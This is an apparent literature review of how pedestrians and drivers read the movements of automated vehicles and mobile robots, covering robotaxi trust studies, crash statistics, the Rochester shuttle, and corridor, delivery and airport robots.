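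The car's movement plausibly explains the difference. At 20 metres, the early-braking car had slowed to about 21 km/h and was 3.4 seconds away. The other car was still doing 30 km/h and was 2.4 seconds away when its strip turned green. People may have believed the green light but still preferred to wait briefly for the car to slow. Judged by questionnaires alone, the light would have seemed to work equally well in both cases.

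Even the firmer braking was mild, so the experiment can't show what effect a light would have during an emergency stop. As in the virtual-reality experiments, the gentler braking also started earlier, so the effect of braking gently can't be separated from the effect of braking early. But braking gently and early was good for both pedestrians and passengers. Each participant also rode in the car as a passenger, and passengers felt more confident when it braked gently. A screen inside the car that announced "pedestrian detected" helped them only when the car braked late. After the experiment, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about meeting an AV as a pedestrian, and one was less confident.

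Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, ran their study on a public road in China where companies operate robotaxis commercially. For 20 minutes, 33 people crossed a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights as often as they could. The traffic included buses, trucks, human drivers and robotaxis, one of which was a Pony AI car that the researchers sent back and forth. An experimenter told participants beforehand that this car was a fully unmanned self-driving car, although a safety driver sat in the front and never intervened.

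Trust reportedly rose after the crossings, but the statistical model shows no reliable effect of time by itself (p = 0.2). The change depended on how people answered a questionnaire about dealing with AVs as a pedestrian, including how safe they felt crossing in front of one. A person who scored one point higher on it had 0.69 points more trust before the crossings and 0.82 points more afterwards. Because people filled in this questionnaire at the end, a pleasant 20 minutes could have raised both their questionnaire scores and their trust after the crossings.

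People who admitted to careless crossing habits also trusted AVs more. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the robotaxis always responded safely to these people's mistakes. That is plausible, but the model shows only that their trust was higher overall, not that it grew more than other people's did.

Trusting a driverless car is different from understanding it, because a pedestrian can learn to rely on a car that stops every time without learning to tell from its approach when or where it will stop.

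### People who meet robotaxis every week

Interviews with people who live among AVs clearly show the difference between trusting an AV and understanding it. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless cars operate. Most interacted with the cars at least once a week, on foot or as drivers. The table shows how many people raised each point.

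| What people described | People, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| AVs that stopped or got stuck and blocked the way | 27 |
| AVs that drove like a human | 23 |
| AVs that performed reliably and consistently | 20 |
| Not knowing whether an AV had detected them | 20 |
| Being more cautious near AVs | 19 |
| Not knowing what an AV would do next | 18 |
| Letting the AV go first | 17 |
| AVs that drove unlike a human | 11 |
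| AVs that moved predictably | 10 |

These are counts of what came up in conversation, not estimates of how common each experience is. Some people also talked about Teslas with driver assistance, and one had been rear-ended by a Tesla whose driver was asleep. This may have affected their view of driverless cars. The interviews had ended by April 2024, and the software has changed since then.

Several people were certain that an AV would not hit them. One had ridden in AVs so often that they knew the cars would stop "even when you don't want them to stop". Another called the cars safe and respectful of pedestrians in other ways, but might still have had no idea why one was waiting. An AV can be reliable over many encounters yet hard to predict in a single one, and only predictability within the encounter helps someone decide when to step off the kerb.

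People without that confidence mostly held back. One stopped at night to let an empty car go by, and another said they would wait for an AV to pass instead of crossing in front of it. By contrast, ten people took advantage of the cars' caution.

Some people tried to communicate with AVs as they would with a human driver, even when there was nobody to respond. Nine had tried to make eye contact, and seven had used their hands, head or body. One person who still looked for a human face attributed this to how they had been "programmed". Seventeen people described responding to the vehicle's speed, slowing or stopping, and one said they would be more likely to go in front if they could see it slowing down.

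When asked what an external display should show, 32 people wanted to know what the AV was about to do and 30 wanted to know whether it had detected them. Sixteen thought this information was unnecessary because the cars already drove so carefully. The interviewers had raised the subject of displays, which may partly explain the demand. But it makes sense that people would be unsure whether an AV had detected them, since its sensors don't visibly turn towards anyone.

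### Signals that nobody intended

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for moments when an AV's driving confuses other people. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars in traffic (University of Copenhagen, 2023), examining individual scenes in depth rather than counting events. People are more likely to post a video when something odd happens, so the collection shows how misunderstandings arise but not how often.

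*The Halting Problem* takes its name from how often the cars stopped. According to The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, self-driving cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they encounter what their software treats as a problem. The software's designers may regard this as the safe choice, but everyone else also treats a stop as part of negotiating who goes first. A car that stops near a waiting pedestrian appears to be letting her cross, even if it stopped because of a traffic cone.

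Suppose that when human drivers stop beside a waiting pedestrian, 98% do so to let her cross, but that an AV stops for some other reason 20% of the time. A pedestrian who takes every stop as an offer to let her cross will be wrong about the AV ten times as often. She is unlikely to be harmed, because the AV should detect her when she steps out. But after a few stops that were not for her, she has reason to rely less on the next one, even if it is meant to let her cross.

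Pedestrians can also wrongly think that a car is no longer yielding to them. When the hidden driver at Stanford let the car roll forward after a full stop, pedestrians who had accepted the right of way thought they had lost it. Seven of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described AVs that stopped suddenly and then set off again soon after.

Creeping confused people in simulators, and it also bothers people on real streets. One cyclist in the interviews was frustrated when an AV "kept slowly going" towards them instead of stopping.

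Distance can also send an accidental signal. Another cyclist, waiting at a red light, thought it odd that an AV had pulled up about two feet away, when drivers usually leave about five. People judge how careful a driver is being by how much space the driver leaves. The AV may have measured the gap precisely enough to stop that close safely, but the cyclist had no way of knowing that.

Izquierdo and colleagues note that some passengers in the YouTube footage apologised for what their AV had done. An apology can placate a delayed driver, but the passenger usually can't tell a pedestrian what the car will do next, because they don't know either.

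Engineers could remove many of these signals by changing the driving software, without adding a display. The car could wait to move off until it is very likely to complete the manoeuvre, and stop fully instead of creeping. When it has to stop for a reason unrelated to the people nearby, it could pull over first if there is room. These changes would make journeys slower, and a car that waits longer before moving off may block a narrow street for longer.

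### Why few injuries do not prove that people understand

A low injury rate is good evidence that a company's driverless cars rarely hurt pedestrians, but weaker evidence that pedestrians understand them. A collision normally happens only if the pedestrian misjudges the car and neither she nor the car corrects the mistake in time.

The next table compares two imaginary cars with the same safety record.

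| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in which the pedestrian misjudges the car | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Misjudgements that end in a collision | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Encounters that end in a collision | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

People misjudge Car B fifty times as often, but its better sensors and brakes exactly offset these mistakes, so injury figures alone could not distinguish the two cars. Like Car B, the robotaxis in Chang and colleagues' experiment responded safely even when people made mistakes.

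A comparison with human drivers has the same weakness. Automated driving removes the risks of drinking, texting and speeding, and the software can monitor every direction at once. These advantages should reduce injuries, but they don't make the car's next move easier to guess. A car can also hit a child who runs out from behind a van even if its intentions were clear to everyone who could see it.

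Pedestrians can also keep the injury rate down by doing all the yielding themselves. Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied this in *Stopping Aside*. In the Swiss town of Sion, a self-driving shuttle ran through the old centre at up to 20 km/h with an operator on board. In eight hours of video, they found 35 cases of people who stopped walking, stepped aside and turned towards the shuttle to let it pass. The narrowest street on the route was 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle was 2.11 metres wide, which left about 15 centimetres on each side. Someone who met the shuttle there had to wait at the end of the street.

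People in Sion also learned about the shuttle from one another. In one scene, a pedestrian was walking down that street, apparently unaware that the shuttle was behind her. She saw another pedestrian at the far end stop and turn towards her for no obvious reason, so she looked over her shoulder, saw the shuttle, and walked on. The shuttle did not display where it was going, but the stranger's reaction alerted her to it. Such reactions could make a vehicle seem easier to understand on a busy street than it would to someone alone. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality study by Hübner and colleagues in which people crossed earlier and more confidently when they were part of a group.

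The operator often waved or smiled to thank people who had stepped aside. Mlynář and colleagues therefore treat the operator and the shuttle as a single participant in the traffic. Without the operator, the shuttle could still pass safely, but nobody would acknowledge the people who made room for it. It is not known whether people would still make room as willingly, and injury figures would not measure this.

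The 19 people in the American interviews who had become more cautious, and the 17 who let AVs go first, may likewise have prevented some collisions by giving up time. If a city's pedestrians all waited for every robotaxi to pass, the robotaxis would have an excellent safety record even though the pedestrians were worse off.

Researchers need to measure the encounters in which nobody is hurt to find out whether people understand a vehicle. They could record how long pedestrians wait after the car begins to yield, how often they start to cross and then step back, and how often both sides stop. They could also pause a video of a real approach halfway through and ask viewers what the car will do next, as Wallkotter and colleagues did with a robot arm. Robotaxi companies are well placed to do this because their cars' cameras already film these encounters.

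## How human drivers respond to automated vehicles

A driver following an automated vehicle is already moving and has to keep guessing whether it will brake, turn or carry on, whereas a pedestrian who is unsure can wait on the kerb. Drivers in the next lane want to know whether the vehicle will let them in, and oncoming drivers want to know whether it will wait or turn across them.

Wrong guesses are especially dangerous when a following driver makes them, because that driver has little time to correct them. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 1.2 seconds (16.7 metres) apart, and the front one brakes at 6 m/s². A following driver who half expected this might react in one second, brake equally hard, and stop with almost three metres to spare. A surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard will hit the front car at about 25 km/h. If the front car had braked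 at only 2 m/s², the surprised driver could have stopped in time by braking at 2.2 m/s².

Brake lights warn drivers behind only once braking has begun. Before that, those drivers prepare to brake when they see a reason to, such as a red light, a queue or someone at a crossing. They get no such early warning when an AV brakes for something they can't see or wouldn't brake for themselves. Drivers approaching from the side have to predict further ahead, since someone who pulls out because an AV is slowing may be halfway across its path when it speeds up again.

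### Crashes from behind

In most early AV crashes in California, another vehicle rear-ended the AV. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an analysis of reports from September 2014 to March 2017, in which the AV was usually stopped or nearly stopped when it was hit. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reported that the AV was struck from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode. Rear-end collisions make up 33% of all crashes in the United States.

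These percentages cannot show whether an AV is more likely than another car to be hit from behind. Both are shares of crashes, and if a car seldom causes crashes, most of the crashes it has will be caused by other people. AV developers in California must also report crashes to the state, while human drivers probably leave many minor ones unreported.

*Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars at a 40% lower rate than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles at a 91% lower rate than human-driven cars did.

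A car can be hit from behind less often than human drivers are and still be the car in front in a larger share of its rear-end crashes. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers hit another car from behind 100 times and get hit from behind 100 times. With the reductions in the study, Waymo cars covering the same distance would hit another car 9 times and get hit 60 times. The Waymo would be the car in front in 87% of its rear-end crashes, compared with 50% for human drivers.

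Other kinds of crash have fallen further. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas, regardless of fault, over more than 220 million driverless miles. The two studies count different things, but if rear-end crashes fall by less than the total, they will make up a larger share of the remaining crashes.

The 40% figure covers only driverless Waymo cars, so it isn't evidence about other companies' cars. It also doesn't show what caused the reduction. Waymo's software may brake more smoothly or sooner than people do, and either would help the driver behind. Unexpected braking could still have caused some of the remaining crashes.

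Crash categories give only a rough idea of how many rear-end collisions unexpected braking causes. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes involving AVs, of which 191 were rear-end collisions. The front vehicle was slowing in 35 of these and had already stopped in 105. In another 38, the following driver was making a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Unexpected braking would explain at most 18% of the rear-end collisions if it caused only those in which the front vehicle was still slowing, and at most 73% if it also caused all those in which the front vehicle had stopped.

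The true share is probably in between, because a stopped car may have been waiting at a red light for a minute or may have stopped abruptly a second earlier. The low speeds in the early Californian reports also suggest that an AV waiting to turn may start to move and then stop again, while the driver behind, looking sideways for a gap in the traffic, assumes that it has gone. To test this, researchers would need video showing what each AV did in the last few seconds and whether the driver behind could have seen a reason for it.

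### How closely people follow and cut in

Drivers may also leave less room around AVs. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's sensors to compare 706 times a driver cut in front of the Waymo with 3,172 times a driver cut in front of a nearby human-driven car.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
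|---|---|---|
| Median gap left behind | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.5 m | 9.3 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9% | 14% |

People cut in more closely ahead of the Waymo on average, but they made fewer of the tightest cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be taking advantage of a car they know will give way, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and so needs less room. The recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the drivers had noticed that the car was a Waymo.

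The cars' relative speeds also make the smaller gaps less alarming, because a seven-metre gap is much safer when it is growing than when it is shrinking. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the two cars were not getting closer at the moment of entry, and the car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster.

Following too closely is a more direct cause of rear-end crashes. Two studies cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Rahmati and colleagues, found that people kept a shorter time gap behind an AV than behind a human driver. If the gap in the example at the start of this section shrank from 1.2 seconds to 1 second, even the driver who reacted within a second would have no margin. If people follow an AV more closely because they trust it to brake smoothly, its rare sudden stops could therefore be more dangerous.

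### The shuttle in Rochester

A slow shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota, made some drivers impatient enough to endanger other people. The Med City Mover had six seats, an operator on board, and a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h) on streets with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). One operator said drivers pulled out, passed the shuttle and turned in front of it 5 to 20 times a day.

For *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024) watched traffic at junctions and rode the shuttle's route. For comparison, they drove an ordinary car around the same route. They used the same lanes as the shuttle and, like it, turned right only on green, but they drove at up to the speed limit.

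| What other drivers did | Around the shuttle | Around the researchers' car |
|---|---|---|
| Moved out from behind it on straight stretches | 279 times in 191 stretches | 9 times in 200 |
| Cut in front of it on straight stretches | 182 times in 191 stretches | 14 times in 200 |
| Overtook it at a corner with no pedestrian there | 15 times in 190 corners | Never in 200 |
| Overtook it at a corner with a pedestrian there | 10 times in 190 corners | Never in 200 |

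The greatest danger was at crossings without traffic lights. When a driver passes a vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian, the stopped vehicle can hide the driver and the pedestrian from each other until it is too late to avoid a collision. Traffic engineers call this a multiple-threat pass. The researchers saw 10 in 55 crossings that involved the shuttle, and 5 in 924 that involved only ordinary traffic on the same route. The exact ratio is uncertain because so few crossings involved the shuttle, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

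The shuttle itself treated pedestrians well, partly because of its operators. When turning at junctions with traffic lights, it gave way to pedestrians about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for other vehicles. At mid-block crossings, the software could not tell whether someone standing beside the crossing wanted to cross, so it slowed the shuttle slightly and the operator pressed a button if it needed to stop.

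Long queues formed behind the shuttle. Morris and colleagues estimate that these queues account for part of the extra overtaking at junctions, although their analysis used very few overtakes. To find out what else contributed, they showed videos to 85 visitors at the Minnesota State Fair. Each visitor watched four videos in random order, two following the shuttle and two following a white van, with each vehicle shown at 10 and 25 mph. In each video, the vehicle ahead stopped at a crossing and the visitor chose whether to wait or pass.

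| Share who would pass | At 25 mph | At 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 49% | 62% |
| White van | 44% | 56% |

Speed made a clear difference, but the difference between the shuttle and the van was small enough to be due to chance. After a minute and a half behind the slower vehicles, people may have been impatient, or may have expected a vehicle that slow to stay where it was. No pedestrian appeared in the videos. Many people who chose to pass might have waited if they had seen one, but a driver behind a real shuttle often can't see one either.

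The shuttle added to the confusion by flashing its hazard lights when it stopped for a pedestrian. When the visitors were shown a picture of this at a junction, 60% thought the shuttle might be giving way to a pedestrian, but 43% thought it might be loading or unloading passengers. Only 7% suggested loading when a single turn signal was flashing. About 19% said they would drive around the shuttle when its hazard lights were on, compared with 7% when it showed the turn signal.

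In a later driving-simulator study with 46 people, Morris and colleagues put a screen on the back of the shuttle with words and a symbol for a crossing pedestrian. Like Waymo's roof display, the screen showed drivers behind the reason for the stop. Drivers who saw it were almost twice as likely to stop and wait as those who saw hazard lights, and almost 40% less likely to make a multiple-threat pass.

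AV operators in Virginia had found a simpler way to discourage overtaking, which was to creep through a turn instead of stopping while pedestrians crossed. However, creeping made pedestrians and other drivers unsure in earlier experiments, so it may protect pedestrians from the car behind while making them less certain about the AV.

### The same movement with a different label

Drivers in Rochester saw a vehicle that both looked and moved differently from the rest. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) used a simulator to keep the movement the same and change only what 30 drivers believed about who was driving. On a two-lane country road, the car ahead slowed to 45 km/h, and when the participants pulled out to overtake it, they saw another car coming towards them.

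In one session, participants believed the oncoming car was automated. In the other, the experimenter sat at a second steering wheel and pretended to drive it, and the car had an animated driver and no roof sensor. The same software controlled the car in both sessions.

Over 3,438 decisions, participants were about as likely to overtake in front of the supposed AV as in front of the supposed human. With only 30 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The margin of error includes overtaking up to about 9 percentage points more often in front of the human, or 3 points more often in front of the AV. Individual drivers also differed considerably.

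Mohammad and colleagues had expected the label to make no difference. Their participants knew which car was supposed to be automated but had heard nothing beforehand about how AVs drive. People in two earlier studies who accepted smaller gaps in front of AVs had heard about this beforehand.

In some trials, the oncoming car also slowed briefly to encourage overtaking. It decelerated for two seconds, at 2.5 m/s² in "weak nudges" and 5 m/s² in "strong nudges", then returned to its original speed over another two seconds. Neither type of nudge had a measurable effect on people's decisions or on how long they took to decide.

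This may be because people couldn't see the change in the simulator, as Lee and Domeyer suggest. The oncoming car was 240 or 280 metres away when it appeared, and at that distance a car 1.8 metres wide fills less than half a degree of the driver's view. The weaker nudge held it back by only 10 metres in total and the stronger one by 20, which gave the overtaking driver less than a second more. The result shows that a brief dip in speed far away is too weak a signal, but it doesn't rule out slowing down as a signal in other conditions.

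Drivers relied heavily on distance, as pedestrians do. An extra 40 metres between the cars increased drivers' inclination to overtake more than an extra four seconds before the cars would meet. An AV approaching fast from far away may therefore need to allow for drivers pulling out when there is too little time.

Pan and Shi (2025) varied how the AVs drove instead of what people believed about them. Drivers in their simulator kept away from aggressive AVs, and their ratings of the encounter depended on the driving styles of both the AV ahead and the oncoming one. Pan and Shi concluded that AVs should drive the way people expect. Women trusted the AVs less and felt more at risk than men but took fewer risks by objective measures, so asking drivers how safe they feel will not reveal which of them are in most danger.

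### Where the road narrows

When parked cars on both sides of a road leave room for only one vehicle, oncoming drivers have to agree on who goes first, often without a rule to decide it. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* analysed video of 100 such encounters in Braunschweig. The first change in behaviour was usually braking, mostly by the driver who then went second. Drivers who went second also stopped or moved towards the side of the road, while those who went first accelerated more and moved towards the middle. The researchers found no informal rule linking the order of arrival to the order of passing. Hand gestures, headlights and indicators played only a minor part.

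Li, in *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, tested the same movements in a simulator in Leeds. Forty drivers approached a bottleneck at 15 mph (24 km/h) while another car came towards them at the same speed. A message told them that either a computer or the experimenter was driving the other car, but software always controlled it. When the car gave way, it braked to a stop ten metres before the bottleneck, and in half of these trials it also moved a metre towards the edge of the road. Some of the cars described as computer-driven showed a cyan light band, which participants knew meant the car was giving way.

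| Share of trials in which the driver went first without a collision | Braking only | Braking and moving to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed human driver | 77% | 94% |
| Supposed AV without the light | 80% | 96% |
| Supposed AV with the light | 98% | 100% |

The label again made no clear difference. Moving to the edge had a large effect, and drivers also set off about a second and a half sooner when the car moved over. The light helped most when the car braked without moving sideways. Of the 40 participants Li asked, 35 rated the sideways movement as important to their decisions, and only four said the same of knowing who was driving.

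The direction of the movement is consistent with the earlier finding that a stopping car should move towards a pedestrian, because a car that moves towards a pedestrian on the near kerb is also moving to the edge of the road. In both cases the car looks like it is pulling over, which may be why people take the movement as a sign of giving way.

Moving towards the middle to claim the road worked less well for the simulated car than for drivers in Braunschweig. When the car kept its speed and steered a further 0.6 metres towards the middle, 19% of trials ended in a collision, compared with about 8% when it did not. This was partly because the car took up space in the participant's lane. It also kept going whatever the participant did, whereas a human driver making the same move would presumably brake if the other driver did not give way. Li advises against programming AVs to move this way.

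### Careful driving and expected driving

These experiments suggest that people respond mainly to how an AV drives, so its designers can influence the response. The designers still have to choose whether the AV drives as cautiously as possible or as other people expect, which may mean going slightly over the speed limit or taking a gap before someone else does.

The case for caution is strongest where ordinary driving is bad. In Rochester, about three vehicles failed to give way for every four crossings at the unsignalled sites on the route. If the shuttle had copied those drivers, it would have been easier to predict but more dangerous for pedestrians. One of its operators said some drivers drove at 40 mph where the limit was 25. Morris and colleagues cite British figures from 1987 that put a pedestrian's risk of dying at about 5% when hit at 20 mph and 45% at 30 mph, so software that learned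 its speed from such drivers would drive at deadly speeds.

Automated vehicles have reason to drive as others expect, because their caution can lead other drivers to take risks. A shuttle travelling at 11 mph is unlikely to kill anyone, but a driver who loses patience and passes it at a crossing might. The shuttle's low speed does little to protect pedestrians who step out in front of it and into the path of the passing car.

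The two aims conflict less than they seem to. The researchers' car in Rochester kept to the speed limit and waited for green before turning right, yet other drivers hardly ever overtook it or cut it off. The shuttle's low speed, less than half the limit, therefore explains the trouble around it much better than its obeying the law does. Morris and colleagues recommend that such shuttles either travel closer to the speed of the surrounding traffic or avoid busy mixed traffic.

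Local practice still conflicts with the law in some cases, such as where drivers must stop for every pedestrian at a crossing but often don't. An AV should stop anyway, but it can brake early and gently so the driver behind can adjust, and stop well short of the crossing so people can see past it.

The extra distance lets pedestrians and overtaking drivers see each other much earlier. Suppose a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped shuttle is one metre short of its far side, and a driver overtaking at 25 mph sits two metres beyond that side. If the shuttle has stopped two metres before her path, she and the driver first see each other when the driver is six metres away, about half a second before reaching her. If it has stopped ten metres back, they see each other at 30 metres, with 2.7 seconds left. But a vehicle stopped ten metres from a crossing may look parked, in which case more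 drivers will try to pass it.

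## Robots on pavements, in corridors and in workplaces

A car that stops before a crossing leaves the pedestrian room to go, but a robot that stops in a corridor may still be in a person's way. Pavements and corridors have no lanes and few rules about who goes first, so a person and a robot can get past each other in many ways. People there are often talking, carrying something or looking at a phone, and they have little reason to watch a small robot.

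Braking is also a weaker signal from a slow robot than from a car. A robot travelling at 0.33 metres per second that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 6 centimetres, in a third of a second, which is too quick for people to watch it slow down. Someone walking towards it at 1.1 metres per second from four metres away will reach it in 2.8 seconds if it keeps moving towards them and in 3.6 seconds if it stops.

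Robots that treat people as moving obstacles tend to block their paths. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes a "reciprocal dance", in which a robot fails to predict a person's movement and surprises her, and she then reacts in a way it also failed to predict. A robot that allows for everything each person might do may instead find no path that meets its safety criteria, and freeze. One remedy is for the robot to plan on people making some room, but they can only do so if they can tell which way it is going to go.

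### Which side the robot will pass on

In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the observer infers where the robot is going. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor usually knows this already, because it can only be heading for the end behind her. She needs to know whether it will pass on her left or right. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* tested whether signalling the passing side works better than signalling the destination.

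The researchers built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory. Forty-five people, 22 years old on average, played factory inspectors who walked back and forth putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always came the other way, at no more than 0.33 metres per second. Each person met five versions of its planner, in varying order:

- **No legibility:** the robot only tried to reach its end of the corridor without a collision.
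- **Destination:** it also tried to make its destination clear, which in a corridor meant driving straight ahead.
- **Fixed side:** it steered to the left or right, on a side that the researchers had picked at random.
- **Adaptive side:** it predicted which side the person would take and steered to the other.
- **Social Momentum:** it detected which way the two were starting to pass each other and exaggerated that movement.

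| Planner | Competence rating (1 to 9) | Time from resolving the conflict to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.6 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.2 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.2 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 0.3 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.1 s | 9% |

To get the times in the table, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their speed and direction. They treated the conflict as resolved once that distance stayed above 0.8 metres. With Social Momentum, this happened while they were still more than two metres apart, whereas with the destination planner it happened almost as they passed.

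People also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side planners than with the other two. One participant complained that the destination robot "ignored my location". Another said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style", and people thought it no more competent than the robot with no legibility. A clear signal seems to improve people's opinion of a robot very little if the robot keeps to the side they were about to take.

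Custom explains only part of this. In 69% of all meetings, the person and the robot passed each other on one particular side, which suggests that people had a usual side. They kept to it most often when the robot gave no sign of a preference (81% with the destination planner and 76% with no legibility). They kept to it in only 51% of meetings with the fixed-side robot, yet those conflicts ended sooner. Signalling a side early therefore helped even when it was the unusual side.

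It is less clear that people understood the robot better. The researchers added the measures of timing and shared avoidance after the main analysis, and the predicted distance grows whenever the robot moves aside, whether or not the person has understood why. When asked if they could quickly tell the robot's destination, people gave similar answers for all five planners. This question may have been a poor test, since the destination was never in doubt. The researchers also acknowledge that, for the two adaptive planners, signalling a side is hard to separate from making room.

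### Passing someone who is distracted

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered three of the planners: no legibility, adaptive side and Social Momentum. The distraction worked, since these people rated the mental demand about twice as high as the first group did and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

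The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence of this, but most of the benefit remained. Conflicts ended 2.4 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.8 seconds with the adaptive planner, and 0.8 seconds with no legibility. People also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no legibility, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ reliably.

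So people can walk more smoothly around a legible robot without thinking any better of it. Similarly, Sripada and colleagues found that a car's sideways movement influenced people who could not say what it meant. A questionnaire alone would not have detected either effect.

The planner's observer model already includes a number for inattention, λ, which divides the cost of every path before the model compares the goals. In the worked example with two goals, the bent path gave the true goal a probability of 0.68, and doubling λ would lower that to 0.59. A robot could raise λ for someone on the phone and exaggerate its path more, but the researchers have not yet tried adjusting λ to the person. Their results also come from one slow robot meeting one person at a time, and people who had no fear of being hurt could concentrate on the recording.

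### Body movement, lights and words

A robot with legs can lean, crouch or bow without changing its path. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared such movements with other ways of announcing the same action. They filmed Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it turned, passed people, set off or met a pedestrian at a crossing. In each scene, its path stayed the same and only the signal changed. Spot might lean into a turn or bow to a pedestrian, show a light, or display or speak a phrase such as "turning left".

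In an online survey, 210 people each watched ten clips and picked the robot's next action from six answers. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Body movement raised accuracy to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. People were no more accurate with two consistent signals than with lights, speech or text alone. They were also slightly less confident with body movement than with no signal (4.2 against 4.7 on a 7-point scale), although they were right three times as often.

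In some clips the signals contradicted each other, such as a lean to the left with text announcing a right turn. Cohen and colleagues report that these contradictions lowered confidence, and lowered it more when the body contradicted another channel than when two other channels disagreed, such as text and a light. But confidence did not fall below its level with no signal, and trust dropped only a little, which was less damage than they had expected. This is weak reassurance, because people watching at home risked nothing, and their average confidence does not show which signal they believed.

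The result also does not show that words are better than legible motion. The robot always took the same path, so its path could not help viewers choose between signals, and nobody had optimised its postures. The clips also showed an enlarged display, and viewers had just seen a diagram explaining the signals. A passer-by on a busy pavement would first have to look at the robot.

### Who steps aside

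For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked alongside delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. The first was in one of the most crowded parts of the city. The robots there were 72 centimetres tall, and people hurrying past rarely looked down, so near-collisions and last-moment swerves were frequent. At the other site, a quieter district of homes and offices, people often stopped to watch.

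At both sites, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way to them. When a person blocked its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite message asking to be let past, but it did neither for dogs, boxes, banners or other robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) calls the unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots "robot privilege", and adds that the robots quietly drove around non-human obstacles. The paper describes almost the same polite message, so it may draw on the same fieldwork and should not count as separate confirmation.

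The robots could evidently find a way round people, but they asked them to move instead. Most reviews of car displays advise against giving instructions. A pedestrian also needs to know which side the robot will take, and the request to move leaves that out.

Reactions also varied with the time of day. At lunchtime the robots kept stopping and honking, and office workers on their way out called them a nuisance. Workers coming back from lunch were more inclined to pat them. Cheon and Shin give no counts, and they describe their findings as partial because their paper is mainly about the method.

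Airport passengers do similar work for cleaning robots. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two of them for six hours at a large European airport. In one scene, a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They all stopped too, waited a few seconds and began to walk around it. But the robot had not stopped to let them pass, and it set off again into the path of the mother and child, who had to hurry to get past. Self-driving cars cause the same confusion when they stop for no visible reason.

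In another scene, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue, and the people on either side stepped apart to let it through. It stopped, turned its steering wheel one way and then the other, and drove around the queue, so a third person had to move. Drivers and pedestrians often offer each other gaps like this, but the robot did not take the gap or signal that it wouldn't.

Brown and colleagues also saw travellers pull their bags out of a robot's way outside the toilets, and a supervisor drive one away after it got stuck among passengers leaving a plane. The researchers chose revealing incidents, so their video cannot show how common such trouble is. They accept that the robots, which mostly avoided collisions, may be good enough for the airport as it is now. But the robots depend on small adjustments by passengers and a good deal of supervision by cleaners, which a count of collisions would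 not record.

In the corridor experiment, people did 77% of the avoiding with the best planner and 91% with the worst. A robot that moves at a third of walking speed probably can't do half the avoiding, but it can commit to a side early so that people need to adjust only once.

### What carries over from cars

The findings about timing are the most consistent. Both in corridors and at junctions, early signals help people, and a machine that stops and starts confuses them.

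Stopping does not signal a robot's intent as clearly as it does a car's. A car's complete stop removes most of the doubt about who goes first, but the airport robot's stop created doubt because the robot was blocking the middle of people's path and gave no indication of when it would move.

Sideways movement towards a person can have opposite meanings for a car and a robot. A car that moves towards a waiting pedestrian appears to be pulling over, so people feel safer crossing, but a robot that moves towards the side where someone is walking gets in their way.

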